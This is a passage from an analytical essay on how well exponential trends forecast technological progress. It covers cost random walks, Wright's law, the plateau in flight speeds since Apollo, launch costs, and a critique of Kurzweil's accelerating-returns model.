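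Larger budgets also require revenue or loans. Phillips reports that the prices AI companies charge have plunged in 2026 because of cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers are using much more AI, but growth in their spending on it has slowed sharply, and borrowing is becoming more expensive.

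## Fifty-three technologies compared

Exponential progress is common outside computing. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues found roughly exponential falls in cost for many non-computing products, including beer. They therefore disagree with Bill Gates, who once called exponential improvement rare and said that "the IT model" had confused people about it. Gates is partly right, though, because computer hardware improves several times faster than almost everything else in the data.

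### Costs as a random walk

The best test of how far such trends can be trusted comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then modelled each one as a random walk with drift:

ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + μ + noise.

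The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost. The noise is a random shock that averages zero, and its typical size, K, is the volatility. Farmer and Lafond use a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 for solar panels, so the price falls by about 10% in an average year but rises in about one year in four.

Drawing a straight line through past data treats a bad year as a temporary departure from the line. In a random walk, next year's change starts from wherever the cost is now, so a bad year raises every later cost and the shocks accumulate. If the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is approximately

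K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks, and the second from the error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. When the drift is estimated from only five yearly changes, the second term is larger for any forecast more than five years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means using only the data up to some past date to forecast later years whose outcome is already known. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One reason is that shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress often follows another. Allowing for this multiplies the predicted variance by about 1.9. However, Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of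 this correction to match the errors. The persistence they measured directly would justify a factor of only about 1.5, so the correction may be making up for other faults in the model.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, which suggests that each technology's rate of progress is fairly stable. When they forecast more than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly less than predicted, but few of the series were long enough to test this.

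### A fast forecast and two slow ones

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. A forecast for 2030 looks 17 years ahead and uses 33 past yearly changes:

median = 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15

variance = 1.9 × 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 1.10

standard deviation = √1.10 = 1.05.

Two standard deviations on a logarithmic scale correspond to multiplying or dividing by e^2.1, or about 8, so the 95% range is about $0.02 to $1.20 in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

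The table shows the same calculation for milk and aluminium, using figures from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017). The milk series measures performance instead of cost, so its forecast is for an index.

| | Solar panels | Milk | Aluminium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | −0.10 | −0.020 | −0.022 |
| Volatility | 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.080 |
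| Median after 17 years (start = 100) | 18 | 71 | 69 |
| 95% range | 2–149 | 53–95 | 23–206 |
| Chance of no improvement | 5% | 1% | 25% |

The costs of milk and aluminium fall at almost the same average rate, but aluminium's cost is much more volatile and has a one-in-four chance of being no lower after 17 years. Noise can easily hide a slow exponential for that long. The direction of costs is clearer for faster-improving technologies, but their costs also tend to be more volatile, so it is harder to predict how far they will fall.

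### The same shape at very different speeds

Lafond and colleagues reused 51 of the 53 series. The table shows what some of their rates would amount to if they lasted 30 years, and is not a forecast that they will. Their solar series is longer than Farmer and Lafond's and gives a slightly faster rate.

| Technology | Logarithmic rate of fall per year | Halving time | Total fall over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
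| Hard disks | 0.593 | 1.2 years | 53 million-fold |
| Transistors | 0.498 | 1.4 years | 3.1 million-fold |
| DRAM | 0.446 | 1.6 years | 650,000-fold |
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 2.4 years | 6,600-fold |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 5.7 years | 38-fold |
| Polystyrene | 0.061 | 11 years | 6-fold |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 18 years | 3-fold |
| Milk | 0.020 | 35 years | 1.8-fold |

All of these would be straight lines on a logarithmic chart, but 30 years of progress at milk's rate would reduce cost less than two years at the transistor's rate would. The median technology of the 51 gets about 7% cheaper each year, which halves its cost every ten years. Computing is far from typical. Only five of the 53 technologies, the first four in the table and DNA sequencing, got cheaper by a quarter or more each year. None of the others got cheaper by more than about 11% a year.

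Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, find a similar spread in improvement rates, from 3% to 65% a year, and propose two reasons. The first is how strongly a product's parts affect one another. An engineer who improves one part of an engine may have to redesign several others, whereas the parts of a chip are easier to change separately. The second is how much a change in size improves performance. Shrinking a transistor improves it in several ways, but few other products benefit so much from resizing. Their model fits known facts, but they leave independent tests of its further predictions to later research.

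Some costs fall for decades and then stop falling. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, estimate that the cost of generating electricity from coal in the United States fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970. It halved about every 20 years, faster than the cost of milk, but then rose 57% by 2006. More than half of the earlier fall came from efficiency. The first plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity, but the average reached about 33% by the 1960s and then stayed there. Current designs have a theoretical limit of about 46%, so efficiency cannot rise tenfold again. Construction costs doubled after 1970, partly because new laws required pollution controls.

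The price of coal has fluctuated for more than a century without a lasting trend. McNerney and colleagues suggest that this is because coal is a traded commodity. If traders could foresee steep yearly falls in its price, they would bet on the falls and drive the price down at once. However cheap coal plants become, their electricity cannot cost less to produce than the coal they burn.

Components that improve slowly limit other products in the same way. Suppose a product costs $100, half of it for a component that halves in cost every two years and half for one whose cost falls as slowly as that of milk. After 30 years the fast component costs less than a cent, but the slow one still costs about $28. The whole product has become less than four times cheaper, although one component has become 33,000 times cheaper. Solar power has this problem to some extent, because the panels have fallen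 in cost faster than the rest of the installation.

### Wright's law

The model above depends only on time. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed a different rule, based on the cost of building aircraft. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. Lafond and colleagues estimate that the cost of solar panels falls by 23% with each doubling.

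If x is cumulative production and c is unit cost, the rule is

c = B·x^(−w),

where B is a constant and w measures how strongly cost responds to production. Now suppose that yearly production grows exponentially, as q = q₀·e^(gt). Adding up everything made until time t gives

x = (q₀/g)·e^(gt),

so cumulative production grows at the same rate g. Putting this into Wright's law gives

c = B·(q₀/g)^(−w) × e^(−wgt).

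Everything before the last factor is constant, so cost falls exponentially with time, at the rate wg. For solar panels, w is 0.380 and cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year. Their product is 0.121, which matches the rate of decline that Lafond and colleagues measured directly. So as long as production grows exponentially, we can't tell from cost data alone which rule applies.

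Nagy and colleagues used hindcasts for 62 technologies to compare how well six rules forecast costs. Wright's law did best, followed closely by an exponential in time. The differences between the rules were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. A rule that used each year's production instead of the cumulative total did worse over short horizons. The sixth rule, which combined Wright's law with a time trend, fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it.

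Lafond and colleagues also found the two rules nearly tied, even though they gave Wright's law the actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know. Wright's law was slightly better, mostly at the longest horizons, where they had few forecasts to compare.

The two rules should be easier to tell apart for technologies whose production grew unevenly, but these technologies don't consistently favor either rule. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the growth of cumulative production varied most for laser diodes, wind turbines, magnesium and titanium sponge, the raw form of titanium metal. Wright's law explains more of the yearly change in cost than the other rule does for titanium sponge, but less for laser diodes and slightly less for wind turbines. For magnesium, the two rules explain practically the same amount.

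### When production stops growing

The choice between the rules matters once production levels off. If solar production became constant, each year would add the same number of panels to a growing total, so each doubling of the total would take longer than the last. Wright's law then gives c = c₀·(1 + gt)^(−w), where c₀ is the cost when growth stops.

| Years after production stops growing | Cost under Wright's law | Cost if the exponential continues |
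|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 58 | 30 |
| 20 | 47 | 9 |
| 30 | 41 | 3 |

Under Wright's law, the first halving of cost would take 16 years and the second another 101. If cost instead fell exponentially with time, it would halve every 5.7 years regardless of production.

Solar production must eventually stop growing. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) use S-curves to forecast how much electricity solar panels will supply. Their median forecast for 2050 is about 85,000 terawatt-hours a year, with a 90% interval of 18,000 to 290,000, and they consider even the most aggressive official scenarios too pessimistic. But on an S-curve, yearly additions peak halfway up. After that, sales of panels other than replacements would fall, and under Wright's law, costs would fall much more slowly.

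Some evidence suggests that this kind of slowdown is common. In *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues compared periods when a technology's deployment was accelerating with later periods of steady growth. Costs fell faster per year in the later period in only 6 of 19 cases, but they fell faster per doubling of production in 10 of 17. Nineteen cases are too few to be sure, because if speeding up and slowing down were equally likely, chance alone would produce six or fewer speedups about one time in twelve.

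Wright's law also implies that production causes costs to fall. This is harder to show than a correlation, because cheaper products sell better, so falling costs can also cause production to grow. Wartime orders help separate the two effects, because governments at war buy weapons even when they are expensive. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, cites a study of weapons made in the Second World War as evidence that production drives down costs.

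But production can't be the whole explanation. Lafond and colleagues cite research that found exponential falls in cost even where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. Their figures for milk imply an 83% improvement with each doubling of cumulative production, which seems too large to come from practice. Milk production grew by less than 1% a year, so even improvements mostly unrelated to that growth would produce a very large figure. The estimate also depends heavily on a guess about how much milk farmers had produced before the data begin.

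For computing, both rules fit the past well because transistor production grew by about 80% a year. If Wright's law is right, computing improved unusually fast partly because its market grew unusually fast, and progress would slow when that market stopped growing.

### Which technologies the data leave out

These datasets probably make steady progress look more common than it is. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their 66 technologies, including crude oil, maize, sugar and nuclear electricity, because they showed no significant improvement. This was reasonable for a study of how improving technologies behave, but we can't tell from the remaining 53 how many technologies improve.

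Nagy and colleagues chose even the original 66 technologies by what data were available, not at random. Lafond and colleagues warn of a "strong sample bias" in their own data because the series came from published studies of falling costs. Researchers have more reason to plot a product's cost when it is falling, and technologies that fail early leave little data. Our World in Data notes that most technologies, including bicycles and fridges, do not follow Wright's law.

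About three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals and metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972. Those series can't show whether progress continued after that, which matters because the cost of coal-fired electricity changed direction around 1970. Farmer and Lafond repeated their test on random halves of the dataset and got similar results. This shows that no small group of technologies produced the findings, but repeating the test this way can't detect a bias that affects the whole dataset.

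A sample of successful technologies would leave out cases like nuclear power, whose cost in the United States generally rose two- or threefold over the period Farmer and Lafond examined. For decades, expert forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) reports that costs also rose worldwide, although South Korea appears to have been an exception.

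A long series can also end because the product changes. The price of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law well from 1909 until Ford stopped making it in the late 1920s. Ford's next cars were better and cost more. McNerney and colleagues conclude that extrapolation may work only while a product has to meet the same standards. Pollution controls likewise changed the standards that coal plants had to meet.

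In July 2026, Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2026) still used Farmer and Lafond's dataset, whose solar prices end in 2013. A programme at INET Oxford, the research institute where Farmer and Lafond work, plans a new public data collection that will cover energy as well as the spread and performance of AI.

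## Aircraft, rockets and crewed flight since the Moon landing

Many claims about computing take the Moon landing as their starting date, but the landing also came at the end of a long run of rapid progress in flight. The top speed of crewed flight rose 800-fold between the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 and Apollo 10 in May 1969, and it has not risen since.

### Top speeds from 1903 to 1969

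| Year | Vehicle | Top speed (mph) | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Wright Flyer | 31 | |
| 1923 | Curtiss racing plane | 267 | 6.4 years |
| 1947 | Bell X-1 rocket plane | 891 | 14 years |
| 1961 | Vostok 1, the first crewed orbit | 17,500 | 3.1 years |
| 1969 | Apollo 10 | 24,794 | 16 years |

Speed doubled every 6.8 years on average, but the pace was very uneven. A 1969 forecast for 2026 would have varied widely depending on which years the trend included.

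| Trend extended to 2026 | Doubling time | Predicted top speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 1903–69 | 6.8 years | 8.4 million |
| 1947–69 | 4.5 years | 160 million |
| 1961–69 | 16 years | 280,000 |

At 8.4 million mph, a trip to the Moon would take less than two minutes. The trend for 1947–69 gives a speed one quarter that of light. Even the slower trend for the whole period would exceed the speed of light in about 2069, which is physically impossible.

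In 1961 the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine, in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, plotted top speeds from walking to horses, trains, aircraft and rockets. The curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so the growth it showed was faster than exponential. He concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982" and worried that this was too conservative.

According to Stine, Air Force researchers had drawn the same curve in 1953 and predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, which is when Sputnik did. Stine reported this after the forecast had come true, so he may have remembered a success and forgotten some failures. But more cautious forecasters did badly in those years. Shortly after Sputnik, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt predicted a crewed trip to the Moon in about 2000.

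### Crewed flight after Apollo

In 1969, the Space Task Group's *The Post-Apollo Space Program*, a report to President Nixon, concluded that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years. *Time* reported that the rocket designer Wernher von Braun thought a landing in 1982 was possible. NASA's most optimistic plans that summer included a lunar base by 1976.

Nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972, and nobody went near it again until April 2026, when the four astronauts of Artemis II flew around it and returned to Earth. NASA (2026) put their greatest distance from Earth at about 252,756 miles, which beat Apollo 13's 1970 record by 1.6%. Hal Finney, a computer scientist whom Sullivan (1997) quotes in a mailing-list post, remarked that extrapolating the distance record from about 1970 would put people at Jupiter by 2000.

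Artemis II re-entered the atmosphere at 24,664 mph, 130 mph slower than Apollo 10's record, according to NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot*. Felton's *Artemis II Was Expected To Break Several Records, But Afterwards?* gives slightly different speeds and explains that NASA chose a gentler re-entry because of earlier heat shield problems. Without that change, the crew might have reached 25,000 mph, less than 1% above the record.

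The two speeds are close because Earth's gravity does most of the accelerating. Any capsule that falls back from the Moon arrives at about 25,000 mph, whether it was built in 1969 or 2026. To go much faster, a crew would have to return from somewhere more distant, such as Mars, or carry far more fuel.

NASA hopes to land people on the Moon again in 2028 with a SpaceX or Blue Origin lander, as CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports. Even if it keeps to this schedule, 56 years will have passed since the last landing. In February 2026 the agency turned Artemis III into a test of docking with commercial lunar landers, and NASA says the crew will stay in low Earth orbit. In October the mission was on track to launch in mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III*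 (2026).

### Airliners and Concorde

Passenger travel speeds levelled off even earlier. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* calculates that the speed of intercontinental travel rose by 5.6% a year from 1900, when ocean liners travelled at about 35 km/h, to 1958, when the Boeing 707 flew at 885 km/h. If that growth had continued, an airliner in 2026 would fly at about 39,000 km/h, much faster than a spacecraft in low orbit, which travels at 28,000 km/h.

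Airliner cruising speeds have barely changed in more than 60 years. According to the MIT School of Engineering, airliners now cruise at about 480 to 510 knots (890 to 945 km/h), compared with 525 knots for the Boeing 707. According to IEEE Spectrum, the Boeing 787 cruises a few per cent faster than the 707, so the sources disagree on whether speeds rose or fell slightly.

Concorde was the exception. It first flew in March 1969, four months before the Moon landing, and entered airline service in 1976. It cruised at more than twice the speed of other airliners, so the top speed available to passengers fell by more than half when airlines retired it in 2003.

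### Why speeds stopped rising

Fuel use was the main obstacle to faster airliners. Air resistance rises roughly with the square of speed, and shock waves add more near the speed of sound. Modern engines save fuel by moving a large amount of air slowly, which suits them to the speeds of the 1960s. Concorde burned 46.85 pounds of fuel per mile and had only 100 seats, according to Mental Floss' *Why Planes Don't Fly Any Faster Than They Did in the 1960s*. That is nearly half a pound per seat per mile.

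Each increase in speed also saves less time than the last. A flight from London to New York takes about six hours at 570 mph. At Concorde's 1,300 mph it takes 3.4 hours less, but doubling that speed would save only another 1.3 hours, and passengers would have to pay much more.

Noise limited the market further. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force when The NESS (2017) discussed it. In June 2025 the president ordered regulators to repeal it. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn't airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* argues that the ban's real purpose was to protect American manufacturers from Concorde, since a rule about noise would have limited noise rather than speed. Boom is developing a supersonic airliner, so it has an interest in blaming regulation. The ban surely closed some routes to Concorde, but it can't be the whole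 explanation for the small market, because Concorde was free to cross the Atlantic and still only 14 entered airline service.

For rockets, the physics is harsher. Energy of motion rises with the square of speed, so a capsule travelling at the predicted 8.4 million mph would need about 116,000 times as much energy as Apollo 10. That is equivalent to about 1.7 kilotons of TNT for every kilogram. A rocket must also carry the propellant it will burn later, which adds to the mass it has to accelerate. The rocket equation gives the result:

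starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(gain in speed ÷ exhaust speed).

The best chemical engines expel exhaust at about 4.4 km/s. The required masses below are calculated without accounting for gravity, air resistance or the weight of empty tanks.

| Gain in speed | Starting mass per kilogram delivered |
|---|---|
| 11 km/s (about Apollo's top speed) | 12 kg |
| 22 km/s | 150 kg |
| 44 km/s | 22,000 kg |

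Equal gains in speed therefore need exponentially growing amounts of propellant. To reach 8.4 million mph, a chemical rocket would need a starting mass of at least 10³⁶⁰ kilograms. Another kind of engine could avoid this limit, but no one has built one that could carry a crew at close to that speed.

People stopped going to the Moon because of money, not physics, since they already knew how to get there. The cuts began before Apollo 11 flew. The Space Task Group reported that NASA's spending had fallen over three years from a peak of almost $6 billion a year to about $4 billion, and that its workforce, including contractors, had dropped from 420,000 to 190,000. It added that the race with the Soviet Union had been won for the time being, and that the public no longer felt the frustration over Soviet successes that had helped to justify the programme.

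### The cost of reaching orbit

Launch costs also stopped falling, but they later began to fall again. Harry Jones of NASA's Ames Research Center compared several decades of launches in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018). The Saturn V figure below is a rough estimate, based on a capacity of 140 tonnes and a cost of $185 million per launch in about 1970 dollars.

| Rocket | Cost per kilogram to low orbit (approximately 2018 dollars) |
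|---|---|
| Saturn V, 1967–73 | $9,000 |
| Average rocket, 1970–2000 | $18,500 |
| Space Shuttle, 1981–2011 | $54,500 |
| Falcon 9, 2018 | $2,700 |

The rate at which launch costs have fallen depends heavily on the starting point. Per kilogram carried to orbit, Falcon 9 was 20 times cheaper than the Shuttle but only about three times cheaper than the Saturn V. From the Moon landing to 2018, the cost per kilogram halved about every 28 years, a little faster than the cost of milk. The Falcon 9 figure is also on the low side, because it divides the standard price by the most the rocket can lift when SpaceX doesn't recover the booster. With recovery, the cost is closer to $3,500 per kilogram.

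One explanation for why launch costs stayed flat for so long, consistent with Wright's law, is that manufacturers built too few rockets to learn much from production. This fits the Saturn V, which flew only 13 times. It fits the Shuttle less well, since it remained expensive over 135 flights. Technicians had to inspect and repair each orbiter extensively between flights, so reusing it saved little. The number of launches also doesn't explain most of the later fall in costs. Falcon 9 already cost about $4,300 per kilogram in 2013, when it had flown only a handful of times and SpaceX had yet to reuse a booster, so cheaper design and manufacturing must have come first.

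### Was speed the wrong measure?

Passengers care about more than speed, and air travel did improve in other ways. The 707 carried 110 passengers up to 6,820 km, according to The Geography of Transport Systems, while the Airbus A380 of 2007 carried 555 up to 14,800 km. Inflation-adjusted fares fell, and safety improved most of all. Arnold Barnett of MIT estimated in 2024 that the risk of death had fallen from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, halving about every nine years.

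These gains show that aviation kept improving, but they don't make the forecasts right. Some of these measures also levelled off. Most of the growth in seats had happened by 1970, when the Boeing 747 offered 385, and extra range has little value beyond 20,000 km, the distance to the far side of the Earth. The 787 used 20% less fuel, yet Cascade PBS (2009) described it as a small gain from an old technology whose progress had levelled off.

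Researchers who search for a rising trend can also easily find one. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, looked for a simple measure of progress in space exploration with "a useful trend" and chose spacecraft lifespan. They found that it doubled every seven years for craft sent to other worlds, although it grew at less than half that pace for NASA's more recent craft.

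Their method exaggerates the trend. They plot each craft's lifespan against the year it stopped working, and the earliest launches are from 1959. A craft that stopped in 1965 could have lasted six years at most, but one that stopped in 2015 could have lasted 56. The longest lifespans could therefore rise on this chart even if engineers had never improved a design.

### What the speed curve left out

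Stine knew that trains and aircraft had each followed an S-curve, and that a new kind of vehicle had taken over each time. Because the combined curve was still rising, he inferred that another breakthrough had to arrive within 20 years. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, dismisses such trends as "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". That criticism is too broad, since Nordhaus's record of computing also links very different machines, and computing kept progressing rapidly for decades after 1945. But a combined curve keeps rising only if a better device is available when the old one reaches its limit, and Stine had no candidate to replace the rocket.

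The earlier growth rate of aircraft speed records did not predict their slowdown either. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that official records rose by 16 mph a year until the mid-1950s, then by 129 mph a year until 1965, when growth almost stopped. If records had kept rising by 129 mph a year, the record would now be about 9,900 mph. The actual record is 2,193 mph, set by a Lockheed SR-71 in July 1976.

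A forecaster in 1969 could have found better clues in the rocket equation and NASA's budget. Both were hard to interpret, because the same equation had held in 1953, when the Air Force's optimistic forecast proved right. At that time chemical rockets still had room to improve, and the US government was about to spend $24 billion on reaching the Moon. By 1969 chemical rockets could make crewed flight only a little faster, and Congress was unwilling to pay for the next step.

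## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Stine joined trains, aircraft and rockets into one rising curve, but he couldn't say what would replace the rocket. Ray Kurzweil drew a similar curve for computing and added a mechanism meant to explain why replacements would keep coming. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) starts from evolution, where the best methods of one stage help to create the next, so progress speeds up. Success also attracts more resources, which speeds it up further. Kurzweil applies this reasoning to life on Earth, to all technology and, with equations, to computing.

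### The equations

The clearest version is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

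Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is growth at a constant rate. The solution is

W = W₀·e^(c₁c₂t),

and V grows at the same rate because it is proportional to W. So far this is an ordinary exponential.

Kurzweil then adds spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially as N = c₃·e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing that people buy, N × V:

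dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t)·W.

Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially. Integrating gives

W = A·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t)],

where A is a constant. This is a double exponential, an exponential inside another. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date.

The final formula in the 2001 essay, Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), contains a slip. It reduces to an exponential of t², so its growth rate rises linearly instead of exponentially. The appendix corrects the error.

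The result depends on knowledge growing at a rate exactly proportional to computing power, V. If knowledge starts at a pace that would double it every two years, it grows 1,024-fold in 20 years. If its growth rate were proportional to V^0.9 instead, it would grow only about 190-fold. With V^1.1, it would grow 135,000-fold and reach infinity nine years later. Kurzweil offers no measurement showing that the exponent is 1.

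Kurzweil calls his assumptions conservative because innovations multiply one another's effects instead of adding up. But his appendix shows that if every addition to knowledge multiplied computing power by a fixed factor, the equations would give infinite knowledge at a finite date. He rejects that result because matter and energy seem to be finite and because past data match a double exponential. Since he chose the model partly to match those data, the match is weak evidence that its mechanism is right. The appendix also derives a double exponential from network effects, without any growth in spending.

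### The chart of 49 machines

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of the calculations per second that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, from 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale the points curve upwards. He found that computing per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. His fitted formula is

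log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11,

where S is the number of calculations per second for $1,000.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 years |

Kurzweil describes the machines only as "famous" and gives no rule for choosing them. In Jurvetson's *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), which extends the chart to 2016, each point represents an attempt to build the best computer of its day. This is a sensible way to track the most advanced computers, but it leaves out the ordinary machines that most people used. Some of the machines also had no market price. One was a British code-breaking machine from the Second World War, which, like the Apollo computer, was not for sale.

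The evidence for acceleration depends most on the early machines, because the curve is much less pronounced without them. Kurzweil's formula implies that computing per dollar improved about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus, using a larger collection of devices, could not distinguish the pre-war trend from no progress. The data for those years are too poor to settle the size of the gain, but a long flat period followed by a steep rise differs from a smooth acceleration.

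The formula also conflicts with Kurzweil's explanation of it. In his model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending on computing. The formula's growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, so spending should have risen by the same factor. His appendix puts spending at about $1 trillion a year in 2005, which would imply almost $300 billion a year in 1905, when the industry consisted of adding machines and punched-card tabulators. Spending must have grown far more than 3.4-fold, so each extra dollar must have added less and less to the growth rate, but the model doesn't include diminishing returns.

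### Five technologies and a missing sixth

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new technology takes over as the old one nears its limit, so that successive curves form one rising trend. In his account, computing has already moved this way from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and then integrated circuits.

The joined curve rises steadily only if new technologies arrive regularly. If each one improves computing 1,000-fold and gives way to the next after 20 years, computing doubles every two years on average. If the next arrives ten years late, the average doubling time becomes three years. A double exponential requires the improvements to get larger or the intervals to get shorter. Better design tools can help engineers find a successor sooner, but only if one is physically possible.

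The move to electronic machines in the 1940s is a strong example in Kurzweil's favour, since computing costs then fell about 91-fold in ten years. Later changes of pace fit his account poorly. By Nordhaus's figures, progress slowed while chips were replacing separate transistors, then sped up sharply around 1985, although no new kind of component took over at that time.

In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips, perhaps with carbon nanotubes instead of silicon. He was partly right, since the cost of a transistor stopped falling quickly and manufacturers now stack memory chips. But AI chips are still silicon integrated circuits. Designers have improved them a lot by adapting them to AI, but no sixth technology has restored the old pace.

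### Tuomi's objections and Kurzweil's reply

The most detailed early criticism came from Ilkka Tuomi, then a researcher at the European Commission. His paper *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* argued that neither chips nor prices had followed a steady exponential trend.

He plotted the transistor counts of Intel's processors and found that they doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. He was right that growth was irregular and that the popular claim of a doubling every 18 months was wrong. At that rate, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than the 42 million it had.

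But he went too far in concluding that Moore's law "never was valid". The number of transistors in Intel's processors doubled every 24.5 months on average from 1971, when its first processor had 2,250, until 2000. That is very close to the two years Moore predicted in 1975. Transistor counts also provide little evidence about Kurzweil's chart, which shows speed per dollar.

Tuomi used quality-adjusted estimates of personal computer prices, but he made a mistake when he converted the yearly price declines into the time prices took to halve.

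| Period | Fall in price per year | Tuomi's halving time | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–89 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–94 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–99 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |

Tuomi's figures match the formula for a quantity that rises by 18%, 34% or 41% a year, but prices were falling. A price that falls by 41% a year keeps 59% of its value, so it halves in ln 0.5/ln 0.59 = 1.3 years, or 16 months. With this correction, prices in the last period halved faster than the 18-month rule that Tuomi was attacking, and the three periods together show the acceleration that Kurzweil claimed. The rate of decline still wasn't constant, so Tuomi's main point stands. The estimates are also uncertain, as another that Tuomi cites for 1995–2000 has prices falling by only 17% a year.

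Kurzweil replied to Tuomi by comparing the 1967 MIT machine with his own later $2,000 computer, which was 4,000 times as fast. If the first cost $4 million and he bought the second in 2003, computing per dollar improved about 8 million-fold, doubling every 19 months on average. This average doesn't show that the pace was steady, which is what Tuomi doubted. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that Kurzweil accused Tuomi of thinking progress was linear, which Tuomi had never claimed.

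Kurzweil did not answer Tuomi's more interesting objection in that exchange. Exponential growth sustains itself, but Tuomi argued that the chip industry had run out of customers several times and that new markets had rescued it, first calculators, then personal computers, then the web. Kurzweil could answer that better chips created those markets, which is partly true, but his equations include nothing that would make a new market appear when the industry needs one.

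### Exponential or super-exponential?

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested whether progress in information technology has been exponential. They used six series on data storage, data transmission and calculating speed, measured both with and without cost, and kept only the machines that set a record. A single exponential did not fit any of the six, because doubling times had shrunk.

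They then compared three replacements: a hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential, and two ordinary exponentials joined at a break. They scored each curve on its fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to show which curve was best. All the curves lie close together over the years with data and diverge widely afterwards.

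The study's database dates from 2006, so it could hardly reflect the later slowdown in processors. That slowdown counts against both the hyperbola and the double exponential, which require doubling times to keep shrinking. Joined exponentials can fit it by adding another break, but a curve that allows a new break whenever the trend changes is of little use for forecasting. Nagy and colleagues make the same criticism.

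The online essay *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) defended Kurzweil's curve with newer hardware. It fitted the curve by eye, added a $270 AMD graphics card and concluded that the trend still held. Kurzweil's formula, however, predicts a card about 140 times as fast at that price. A gap that size is easy to miss on a chart that covers 21 orders of magnitude.

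A former chip designer objected in the comments that the last three 100-fold improvements in computing per dollar had taken six, nine and eleven years. That means the doubling time lengthened from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7.

The essay also forecast that computing per dollar would improve about 1,000-fold by 2030 on the super-exponential trend, or tenfold on an exponential one. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, the super-exponential trend would mean a 15-fold improvement and the exponential one a 2.5-fold improvement. Epoch AI's data on AI chips match the exponential trend, with a 2.5-fold improvement over that period.

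### How the hardware forecasts turned out

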